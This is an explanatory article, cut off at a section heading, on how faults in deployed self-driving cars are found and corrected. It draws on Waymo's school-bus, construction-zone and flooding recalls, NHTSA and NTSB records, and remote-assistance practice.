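# Fixing Errors in Deployed Self-Driving Cars: Targeted Corrections, Rule Overrides and Why No Single Remedy Exists

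## How a self-driving car decides, and where its errors arise

In a self-driving car, software does all the steering, braking and accelerating, and no person sits ready to take over. Several companies now run such cars as taxis. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, builds its software. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into active construction zones. Companies mostly correct such mistakes one at a time, with new training data, map changes, hand-written rules, limits on where the cars may drive, or advice from remote staff. They do so largely because of how the software makes decisions.

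### From sensor data to steering

The driving stack is all the software between a self-driving car's sensors and its wheels. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical stack as a chain of four parts: perception, prediction, planning and control.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second. A cyclist is riding 36 metres ahead at 5 metres a second, and a van is parked at the kerb 20 metres beyond the cyclist. If neither changes speed, the car and the cyclist will both reach the van in four seconds, just when the cyclist is out in the lane to get round it.

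Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist with a position and a velocity, a stationary van, and the area of road that is free to drive on. Prediction uses that description to forecast where each road user will be over the next several seconds. It might give a high probability to the cyclist swinging out around the van and a low probability to the cyclist braking behind it. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, perhaps dropping back until the cyclist is past the van. Control converts the chosen path and speed into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

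Suppose perception places the cyclist correctly but mislabels the van as a vehicle waiting in traffic. Prediction therefore forecasts that the van will pull away and the cyclist will ride straight on. The planner finds clear road to the cyclist's left and keeps the car at the same speed, and control carries out the plan exactly. A bystander sees a reckless overtake. An engineer who looked only at the last steps might try to repair the planner, even though it responded correctly to its inputs.

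*End-to-end* designs, discussed below, grew partly out of frustration with this kind of cascade. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives one of many simpler examples, in which a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, an engineering post from the robotaxi developer Motional, points out a second weakness of the chain, which is that each part passes on only the information that engineers chose in advance. For example, a cyclist who glances over her shoulder is probably about to move out, but the forecast can't take the glance into account if nobody defined a field for head movement.

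Errors can also arise after detection, when the car chooses its response. In a defect notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A month later, the company reported cars entering freeway construction zones at speed. It wrote that the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). These two faults produce the same behaviour on the road but need different repairs.

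It is harder to say where the error arose in a May 2026 collision. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a police officer directing traffic signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. If that account is right, the stack may have read the scene reasonably at each moment, but it failed to retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view.

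### Separate modules, one network, and the designs in between

Building a self-driving car's software from separate modules makes it easier to repair. If the record of a drive shows that the perception module mislabeled a van, engineers can work on that module alone. The drawback is that each module has its own measure of success. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that perception may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning. Such a metric can penalize a missed car in a distant driveway as much as a missed cyclist in the lane.

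An end-to-end model, in the narrow sense, is one network that its developers train as a whole, from sensor data to driving path. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the documentation of an open-source driving project, explains that such a network has no lane detector or traffic-light detector. Whatever it has learned about lanes and lights exists only as patterns of numbers in its internal layers, which a final stage turns into a path. Developers don't have to decide in advance which facts about the cyclist matter, but after the reckless overtake they also have no van label to look up. Autoware lists debugging and validation among the open problems of such networks.

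*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that early end-to-end stacks were also more sensitive to conditions unlike their training data, and that modular stacks still predominated on the road for these reasons. That claim needs some care because the two categories increasingly overlap. Many systems called "end-to-end" keep a good deal of internal structure, but they all train every part for the final driving behaviour.

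Waymo uses this mixed design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a slower model trained on both images and language interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that forecasts other road users' behaviour and generates paths for the car. During training, the correction signal runs back through the whole system, as in an end-to-end model. But the system also produces explicit intermediate descriptions of objects and road elements that engineers can inspect, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

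Motional has partly done the same, merging prediction and planning into one jointly trained system. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) cites a research design, PARA-Drive, that runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel rather than in sequence.

All this comes from developers describing their own products. Waymo also has a commercial stake in the argument. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned about competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. Whoever is right, when a mixed design gives the planner both explicit objects and learned numerical summaries, correcting the van's label may not correct the plan, since the planner may have used the summary.

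### Accuracy and predictability

Accuracy is how often perception and prediction match what is there and what happens next. Predictability is how well the developer can tell in advance what the stack will do in a given situation. Suppose perception finds 999 of every 1,000 cyclists, and the one it misses is always on a recumbent bicycle. The developer knows which cyclists it misses, and can test for the error and collect pictures of recumbents. If the missed cyclists instead fit no pattern that anyone can find, accuracy is the same, but the developer doesn't know what to test for or which pictures to collect.

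Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a new forecasting method interacted with existing features that had been harmless until then. Those features were meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a bus with flashing red lights as an obstruction to the bus, and moved the car on. By Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the features had not caused this behaviour before a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software forecast what other road users intended to do. Waymo gave no accuracy figures for the new method, which may well have been better on average than the old one.

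Hand-written rules can also conflict and interact in ways nobody foresaw, as Hu says happened in Motional's older planners. But an engineer can read those rules. A learned component gets its behaviour from examples. A training program adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the component's outputs fit the examples well enough, and no line of code specifies what the component will do about a cyclist beside a van. It can also learn unwanted habits from the examples. Autoware warns that a planner that simply imitates human drivers may learn from those who ignore stop signs.

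Small changes in the input can have large effects on what the car does. Motional's planner, for example, generates a set of candidate paths, and a learned ranker scores them for safety, comfort and likeness to human driving. If following the cyclist scored 0.51 and overtaking scored 0.49 (the numbers are invented), a shadow on the van or a few centimetres' difference in the cyclist's estimated position could reverse the order, and the car would overtake instead. The scores are presumably further apart most of the time, but the developer cannot easily list in advance the scenes in which they are close.

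Errors also build up over time. A slightly wrong path puts the car in a slightly unusual position. The network's input is then a little less like its training data, which makes another error more likely. Hu calls this drift one of the greatest challenges in deploying learned systems. To address it, Motional trains the planner over many consecutive simulated steps, so that its training includes the results of its own mistakes.

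Retraining can also break behaviour that was correct before, because the car uses the same weights in many situations. Training on cyclists beside vans also changes weights that help it handle roadworks or rain. When any change to a system introduces a fault into behaviour that was previously correct, engineers call the fault a regression. The school-bus fault was a regression, though Waymo wrote only of changes to a method and did not say whether they included retraining.

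### Where the car may drive, and who is driving

Developers and regulators prevent some of these surprises by restricting the situations in which the stack operates. The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather conditions and hours in which a car is approved to drive itself, and it changes over time. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to California's utilities commission states that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain for the company on 21 November 2025. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that a year later the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the construction-zone incidents.

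SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* calls this driver assistance. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its domain, and at Level 5 the domain has no limits. Driverless taxis operate at Level 4.

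Who catches an error matters for studying it. In a supervised car, the driver notices the cyclist, brakes, and may never think of it again. Waymo argues that supervised miles therefore conceal faults, because people correct them without realizing it. This argument favors Waymo over rivals that are building up from driver assistance, but the mechanism is plausible. In a driverless car, only the software can stop the overtake, and any error it fails to catch happens in traffic.

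### What a software recall is

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. NHTSA (2016) took the position that software, including later updates, counts as motor vehicle equipment, so developers must report safety defects in it. The agency can find a defect from a record of failures, without an engineering explanation. If the cause is known, a software defect exists even before any failure on the road. The risk must be unreasonable, which generally means that the defect is likely to cause a non-negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths, though a very small number is enough if the hazard is sufficiently grave.

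The U.S. Code's *Notification procedures* require the notice to describe the defect and evaluate the risk. The U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* require the manufacturer to fix the defect free of charge. Cars on the same software release share the same fault, so a defect tends to affect many of them. In the school-bus recall, Waymo listed 3,067 vehicles and put the share with the defect at 100%.

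A robotaxi recall is usually an update that the company sends over the air, so the cars stay in service instead of going back to a workshop. Hogan wrote of one such recall in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that "the taxis aren't going anywhere". Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* notes that a manufacturer must still write to owners by first-class mail, even when the update is already in their cars. Waymo does not have to do this because it owns all the affected cars.

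The date of a recall does not reliably show whether the repair is complete. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school-bus fault on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. On 19 November 2026 it filed two more recalls. It had completed the update for the fault with officers directing traffic on 6 November, but was still working on a remedy for the fault with closed freeway lanes. A completed update also does not prove that the defect is gone. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA was examining the school-bus remedy because most of the incidents under review came after Waymo had declared it complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

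To fix faults like those in these filings, engineers find the cause, contain the danger while the fault remains, correct the part responsible, and check that the correction works without breaking something else. In practice the steps overlap, and engineers often have to contain the danger before they have a permanent fix. For the flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the affected fleet by 20 April 2026. It filed the recall on 6 May and was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA replied.

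## Finding the cause of an error: robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. Approaching drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver ends the signal. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Before engineers can fix this kind of error, they have to know whether the car missed the lights, wrongly predicted what the bus would do next, or made a bad decision despite perceiving the scene correctly.

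### Locating the fault

Engineers first gather every event they can find, from the company's own monitoring, complaints, police citations and the cameras that some school districts mount on their buses. Each source misses some events. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta someone had to witness a violation. Anyone who counted only citations might conclude that the cars behaved far better in Atlanta. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for separate counts of complaints, field reports, legal claims and citations, and for how Waymo had first learned of each incident.

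The engineers then rerun the software on the robotaxi's stored sensor data from each event and look at what each part of the software produced. NHTSA asked Waymo to present this in a form that an outsider could follow, with video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until at least 30 seconds after it, next to synchronized renderings of the car's planned paths and the paths it predicted for other road users. If those did not explain a decision, Waymo had to add further views of perception or planning.

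Even with all the outputs side by side, it may not be clear which part was at fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the event that prompted its investigation. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the left side, past the extended stop arm. A perception error is an obvious possibility, because the bus itself probably blocked the car's view of the stop arm at first. But the car could have driven the same way if the planner had received the right description and given it too little weight.

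Engineers can separate the two by substitution. They rerun the recording but replace perception's output with a description that a person has corrected: a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. If the planner now keeps the car stopped, perception was at fault. If the car still sets off, they keep the corrected description and also replace the forecasts with the other road users' recorded actions over the next several seconds. Here, the bus would stay where it was. If the car now waits, bad forecasts caused the error. If it still drives off, the planner caused it.

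This works best on a stack with cleanly separate modules, because in a mixed design like Waymo's the old error can persist after the label is corrected. The recording becomes less useful once the replayed car acts differently from the real one, since it can't show how the children or the drivers behind would have reacted. A planner that behaves well with perfect forecasts may still take too much risk with ordinary, uncertain ones.

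Once engineers know which part is faulty, they look for the first software release with the fault. They replay the same recording on older releases, starting in the middle of the range and halving the range after each replay. Searching 16 releases takes about four replays, provided every release after the first faulty one also has the fault. Engineers can then concentrate on what changed in that first faulty release.

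The remaining step is to check whether the explanation fits all the events. If some happened under older software or look different on video, the same symptom has another cause as well. In its letter, NHTSA also asked for the exact software version in every incident and a dated list of every relevant design change since March 2020, including which vehicles received each one.

### The fault that Waymo found

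Waymo described similar steps, but no replays, in the recall filing that NHTSA published. The company deployed its 20 August 2025 release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta event happened on the same day, but Waymo did not say whether this was the same incident. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. They traced the rise to an interaction between the new forecasts and the older features for keeping clear of priority vehicles, which made waiting cars drive on.

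A search through the releases would lead engineers to 20 August, but it would not show them which half of the interaction to change. They could have repaired the forecasts, but Waymo describes a change to the priorities, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. The advantage is that the car should stay put even if the software still wrongly classifies it as being in the way. However, the new priority can only work if perception has recognised the bus and its signals.

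On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The same release contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so it is hard to credit any later progress to the change in priorities alone.

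Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations from 25 September to 14 November and reported no collisions. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had a suitable fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, after a review that included figures on how often human drivers pass school buses.

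Koopman accuses Waymo of reacting only once public pressure had started. Waymo's own monitoring recorded an event on 22 September, which partly counters the accusation, but Waymo recognised only later that the event was an instance of the fault. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), an Atlanta television station aired video of a car driving around a bus in September, before the engineers found the cause. The dates don't show whether the company was already on its way to finding the fault without the video.

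### Events that the explanation does not fit

The interaction could plausibly explain why a car stops or slows for a bus and then moves off too early. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this does not match the videos. He writes that in many of them the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, and in at least one it stopped only when it was almost past the bus. He adds that the cars that stopped and then went on were generally not repositioning to get out of the bus's way.

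His point about repositioning is the weaker one. Waymo says the software was wrong about the obstruction, so there may have been nothing to move out of the way of, and driving on would have counted as clearing the path. The cars that never slowed are harder to explain. Waymo describes the defect as affecting cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus. A car that drove straight past had apparently not begun to yield, so something else must have gone wrong earlier, perhaps in perception.

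The dates raise a similar doubt. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that the city's public schools had recorded six cases since May. If any of these came before the August release, the new forecasts cannot have caused them. Waymo also said its engineers were studying "increased rates" of such events, which suggests that some had happened earlier.

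Koopman sees a problem for Waymo whether the behaviour was old or new. If the cars had been passing stopped school buses all along, he asks why Waymo had not known, or had not acted. If the behaviour was new, then millions of safe miles on older software were little evidence of how the new software would treat a school bus. He speculates that a move to end-to-end learning caused the change, but he also warns against guessing at the root cause before the investigators report. Waymo confirmed only that it had changed how the software predicts intentions, a much smaller change than switching to a single network.

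The counts also don't match. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district's letter to Waymo of 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Waymo's 12 citations came from everywhere it operated, so at least seven of Austin's violations were not among them. Some may never have led to a citation that Waymo knew of, and some may have had a different cause.

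### What happened after the update

The district complained that Waymo's repair had already failed. It wrote that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient.

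Waymo was still installing the hotfix until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars that committed those violations may have been running the old software. The letter of 5 November was at best premature, but the violations are evidence that the hotfix failed only if at least one of the cars already had it.

This does not explain the later violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives the district's count as 24 by the middle of January 2026, including one violation two days before the district's statement of 14 January. That is five more in about eight weeks. If holidays took up three of those weeks, the rate was about one per school week, down from 1.5. This may be an improvement, but with so few violations it could also be luck.

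Waymo's December recall only reported a software update that the cars had already received in November. Koopman therefore counts one fix twice when he lists the update and the recall as two failed fixes by this point. The update still left the problem partly unsolved, which is a fair criticism of Waymo.

The 12 January violation has the fullest public record because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated it. The NTSB is a federal accident investigator that can issue recommendations but cannot order a recall. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through-lanes each way and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An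 empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who can advise the car but does not steer it. Before the assistant answered, another human driver passed the bus. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the human driver behind it followed.

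Nothing in this sequence resembles the fault in the recall. The car had stopped, and it sent the assistant a question about the signals, not about an obstruction. The change in priorities could not help, because after the "No" the software registered no active signals to wait for. In a replay, correct perception would probably have kept the car stopped, and so would a correct answer from the assistant in Michigan. The wording may also have contributed, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" could answer either. The assistant's reason for answering "No" is not public.

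School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates what the NTSB has found. The NTSB has reported that the assistant gave a wrong answer, but it was still working on the probable cause. It is also examining the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route. Koopman expects such an investigation to take 12 to 24 months. The assistant's mistake also doesn't explain why the software needed help with a bus that had flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight.

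Waymo's next step suggests that it had the same question. According to School Bus Fleet, the company worked with the Austin district on tests with school buses to learn more about the patterns and conditions of their stop-arm lights. Waymo would need such data to improve perception, but not to change which of two priorities comes first. Together with the cars that never slowed and the question sent to Michigan, the tests make it likely that trouble perceiving the signals was a separate cause, which the November change in priorities could not have removed. This remains an inference because the replays are not available.

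### The recall query

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to review the remedy and look for another cause of the error. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's aim to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds details from the query's text. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but its article is based on a full reading of the document. NHTSA closed its October 2025 investigation and replaced it with the query. The agency listed eight citations from the Austin district and treated the total number of incidents as confidential. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall. Waymo may have retired some cars in between, but that is a guess. The query can lead NHTSA to demand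 a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. It had no outcome yet when The Straits Times mentioned it on 20 November.

Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The August release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were 18 incidents in the nine weeks before and 20 in the twenty weeks after (both figures are invented). Most incidents would then have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had halved from two to one.

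Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026 should also be read with caution, because citations depend on cameras and witnesses, and schools are closed for much of the summer. If the claim is right, it is good news about the cars but little evidence that the November update worked. The violations would have ended about four months after Waymo finished installing that update, which suggests some later improvement.

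### Better or worse than human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made a bolder claim about the same update. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), he said the company believed its cars now performed at "a level better than human drivers in this important area". He gave no rate for passing school buses, but said that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. NPR notes that independent analyses support the company's general claim to be safer. But a car can have an excellent crash record and still pass stopped school buses if no children happen to be in its path.

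Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion with a rough calculation. By January, Austin had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars. It had also issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles in general, in an area with about 700,000 residents, and he puts the human rate at around 1%. On these figures, Waymo's rate was roughly ten times higher. The comparison is stronger because both counts come from the same district, so cameras that miss some passing cars should not favour either side.

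The weakness of Koopman's comparison is that a robotaxi drives far more than a private car. NHTSA put Waymo's total at about two million miles a week in October 2025. That is about 650 miles per car if divided among the 3,067 vehicles in the recall, or 1,000 if divided among the 2,000 that NHTSA estimated at the time. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, the robotaxi has two and a half to four times as many chances to meet a school bus. Adjusting for this shrinks Koopman's gap to roughly three to five times, which still leaves Waymo's cars with the worse record. But nobody outside the company knows how many of those miles its Austin cars drove on school mornings, and 24 events is a small sample.

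The two claims also cover different periods, so both could be right. Koopman's 24 violations go back to the start of the school year, and most came before Waymo had finished installing the update, while Peña was speaking about the cars after it. But five further violations from 200 cars in about eight weeks are hard to reconcile with Peña's claim, unless human drivers in Austin were also passing a very high share of the stopped school buses they met.

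To decide between them, we would need that rate per encounter, meaning how often drivers who come upon a stopped school bus with its signals on go past it. The cameras on Austin's buses could provide the human rate if someone counted the drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't. For Waymo's rate, NHTSA asked the company in December 2025 how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, with an answer due on 20 January 2026. Dividing violations by encounters, separately for each software version and for the same streets and school hours, would give a fair comparison with human drivers and show whether the November update had lowered the rate. To find out why the remaining cars drove on, Waymo or NHTSA would still have to replay those events one by one, starting with the cars that never slowed down.

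## Measures outside the driving software: limits on operation and remote help

Waymo's cars drove with the school-bus fault for weeks before the company had installed a fix in all of them. An operator can act much faster without changing the driving software. It can keep its cars away from situations in which a fault matters, or have a person advise a car that gets into one. Both measures can start before anyone knows which part of the stack is at fault.

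### Keeping the cars away from a hazard

Robotaxis plan their routes on a map that the company maintains. If the cars handle water badly and a certain road floods, the company can mark that road as closed, and the cars will route around it. Trips get longer, and people who live on the road lose the service. The software still handles water badly, so a car can make the same mistake on any flooded road that the company hasn't closed.

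A weather limit also covers roads that nobody has flagged. The company picks a trigger, such as a flood warning or a forecast amount of rain, and takes its cars out of the area when conditions reach it. Choosing the trigger is hard because a low one idles cars on many days when the streets stay passable, while some cars will still encounter deep water if it is set high. A rainfall trigger doesn't help with a burst water main, or with a road that is still under water the day after a storm.

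Limiting a car's speed or the types of road it uses gives the software more room for error. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only 16 metres from 25 mph. NHTSA lists a restriction on freeway driving as Waymo's interim remedy for the construction-zone fault of 2026. Restricting freeway driving makes trips slower and moves the cars onto ordinary streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. A lower speed also helps little if the software recognises the hazard in time but drives on.

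Suspending service in a city costs the company all its fares there and leaves riders to find another way home. It also deprives engineers of data on how the software performs in the conditions that caused trouble. Cars already on the road when the suspension begins still have to park somewhere or drive back to their depots through the hazard.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo used most of these measures in recall 26E026, which concerns flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Earlier that month, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo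 car in the city.

According to its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo set weather limits and changed its maps the same day to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. These measures applied to all 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The filing doesn't give a cause for the fault, but Waymo could impose the limits without knowing the cause.

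The limits heavily disrupted service in San Antonio, which Waymo had only begun in February. Waymo stopped carrying passengers there after the two floods. According to Texas Public Radio, it was about to resume in mid-May after its longest pause in the city, and its cars were already back on the streets that week without riders. An empty test car can still block a road or hit someone, and both cars involved in the April incidents were empty.

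The limits did not keep every car out of the water, either. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo later had to pause service in Atlanta after a car there drove into a flooded street. Engadget infers that a software update had not worked. But the recall report describes only limits on where and when the cars drive, so the car in Atlanta may well have responded to water just as the one in San Antonio did. Either the limits didn't cover that street at that hour, or they took effect too late. In May, Waymo paused service in five cities because of flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

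The permanent remedy has taken much longer. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo that its report did not describe the remedy and that it had to file an amended report. No amended report with a final remedy appears to have become public by late November. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentioned only the tighter weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on further software safeguards. By contrast, Waymo had installed a software remedy for the construction-zone fault by 29 June, according to NHTSA.

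Waymo hasn't explained the delay. In May it told the Los Angeles Times that it had found "an area of improvement" for impassable lanes on faster roads (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). Making the cars stop for any water that might be too deep could cause rear-end collisions, because they would also stop for harmless puddles on 40 mph roads. To avoid unnecessary stops, the software has to judge the water's depth, and muddy water hides the road beneath it. This may be why a remedy has taken more than seven months, when a limit on operation took a few hours.

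Cars that stop can cause problems for other drivers, as happened during flooding in San Francisco on 18 November. The city centre had 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Waymo had been following the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not suspend the service until about 11 a.m. By the mayor's count, at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026) describes one that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the only passable lanes. Other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get past, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

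The cars were stranded on city streets, and the recall covers faster roads, so they are not evidence that the recall's limits failed. The car on Oak Street reduced its own risk but made the road more dangerous for everyone else.

### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance lets a car keep working when its software can't resolve a situation alone. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how they use it, and his office published their replies together. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo's reply came from Ryan McNamara, its head of operations.

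According to McNamara's letter, the car's software sends a request for remote help when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might be useful, even if it could confidently proceed without it. Some requests are for simple checks, such as whether the cabin is clean, and others are for a path around an obstacle. Each request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of task. Waymo's agents don't monitor particular cars, so an agent usually knows nothing about the situation until the request arrives.

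The agent then has to understand the scene quickly. Waymo gives the agent live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, which draws on a company blog post. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that its staff can also see the car's planned actions. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the agent can approve it or suggest another path.

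The answer reaches the car as information or a suggested path, and the software decides whether to use it. McNamara gives the example of a car that received a suggested route but detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way, so it waited until the cyclist had passed.

This safeguard is strongest for suggested paths, which the car can check against what its sensors detect. It is weaker when the car asks about something it can't determine itself, such as whether a school bus has its signals on, because it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, like the "No" given in Austin. All the developers assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, reasonably cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt.

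After a Waymo car requests remote help, its software keeps driving and trying to resolve the problem. McNamara writes that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over. At Motional, most requests come from cars that are stopped or moving very slowly.

The companies differ on whether a person may move the car directly. Tesla's staff may do so as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

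Companies also use remote help to contain particular faults. In the construction-zone recall, Waymo enabled more assistance for cars that end up inside a freeway work zone. An agent may be able to get such a car out, but by then the car has already made the mistake. Engineers can also use remote help to find what to improve. Motional wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After it improved lane changes and other ways of avoiding them, the share fell to about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether Motional's cars now ask for help less often overall.

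### How many people answer, and how fast

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time. About half of its agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines. They supported a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or over 40 cars for each agent on duty, though not all the cars were on the road at once. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles every hour, or 340 for each agent on duty. A staff this small is enough only if cars rarely need help and need it only briefly.

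Waymo says its remote agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they take to read the scene. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way from the American centres and 250 from those abroad. Markey's office regards the longer delay as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has found such a threshold for remote assistance.

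The extra tenth of a second probably matters little, because an agent who answers a question spends several seconds looking at the scene anyway. A person steering the car remotely would need up-to-date images at every moment. A car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so remote assistance is far too slow to prevent a collision, with or without the extra delay. McNamara says Waymo didn't design it for that.

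The time a request spends waiting for a free agent can matter much more. To estimate it, we would need to know how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo argued that this number is a poor measure of how well its software drives, since the car resolves most requests itself. That may be true, but the number would also show how close the staff are to their limit on an ordinary day.

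### The San Francisco power cut

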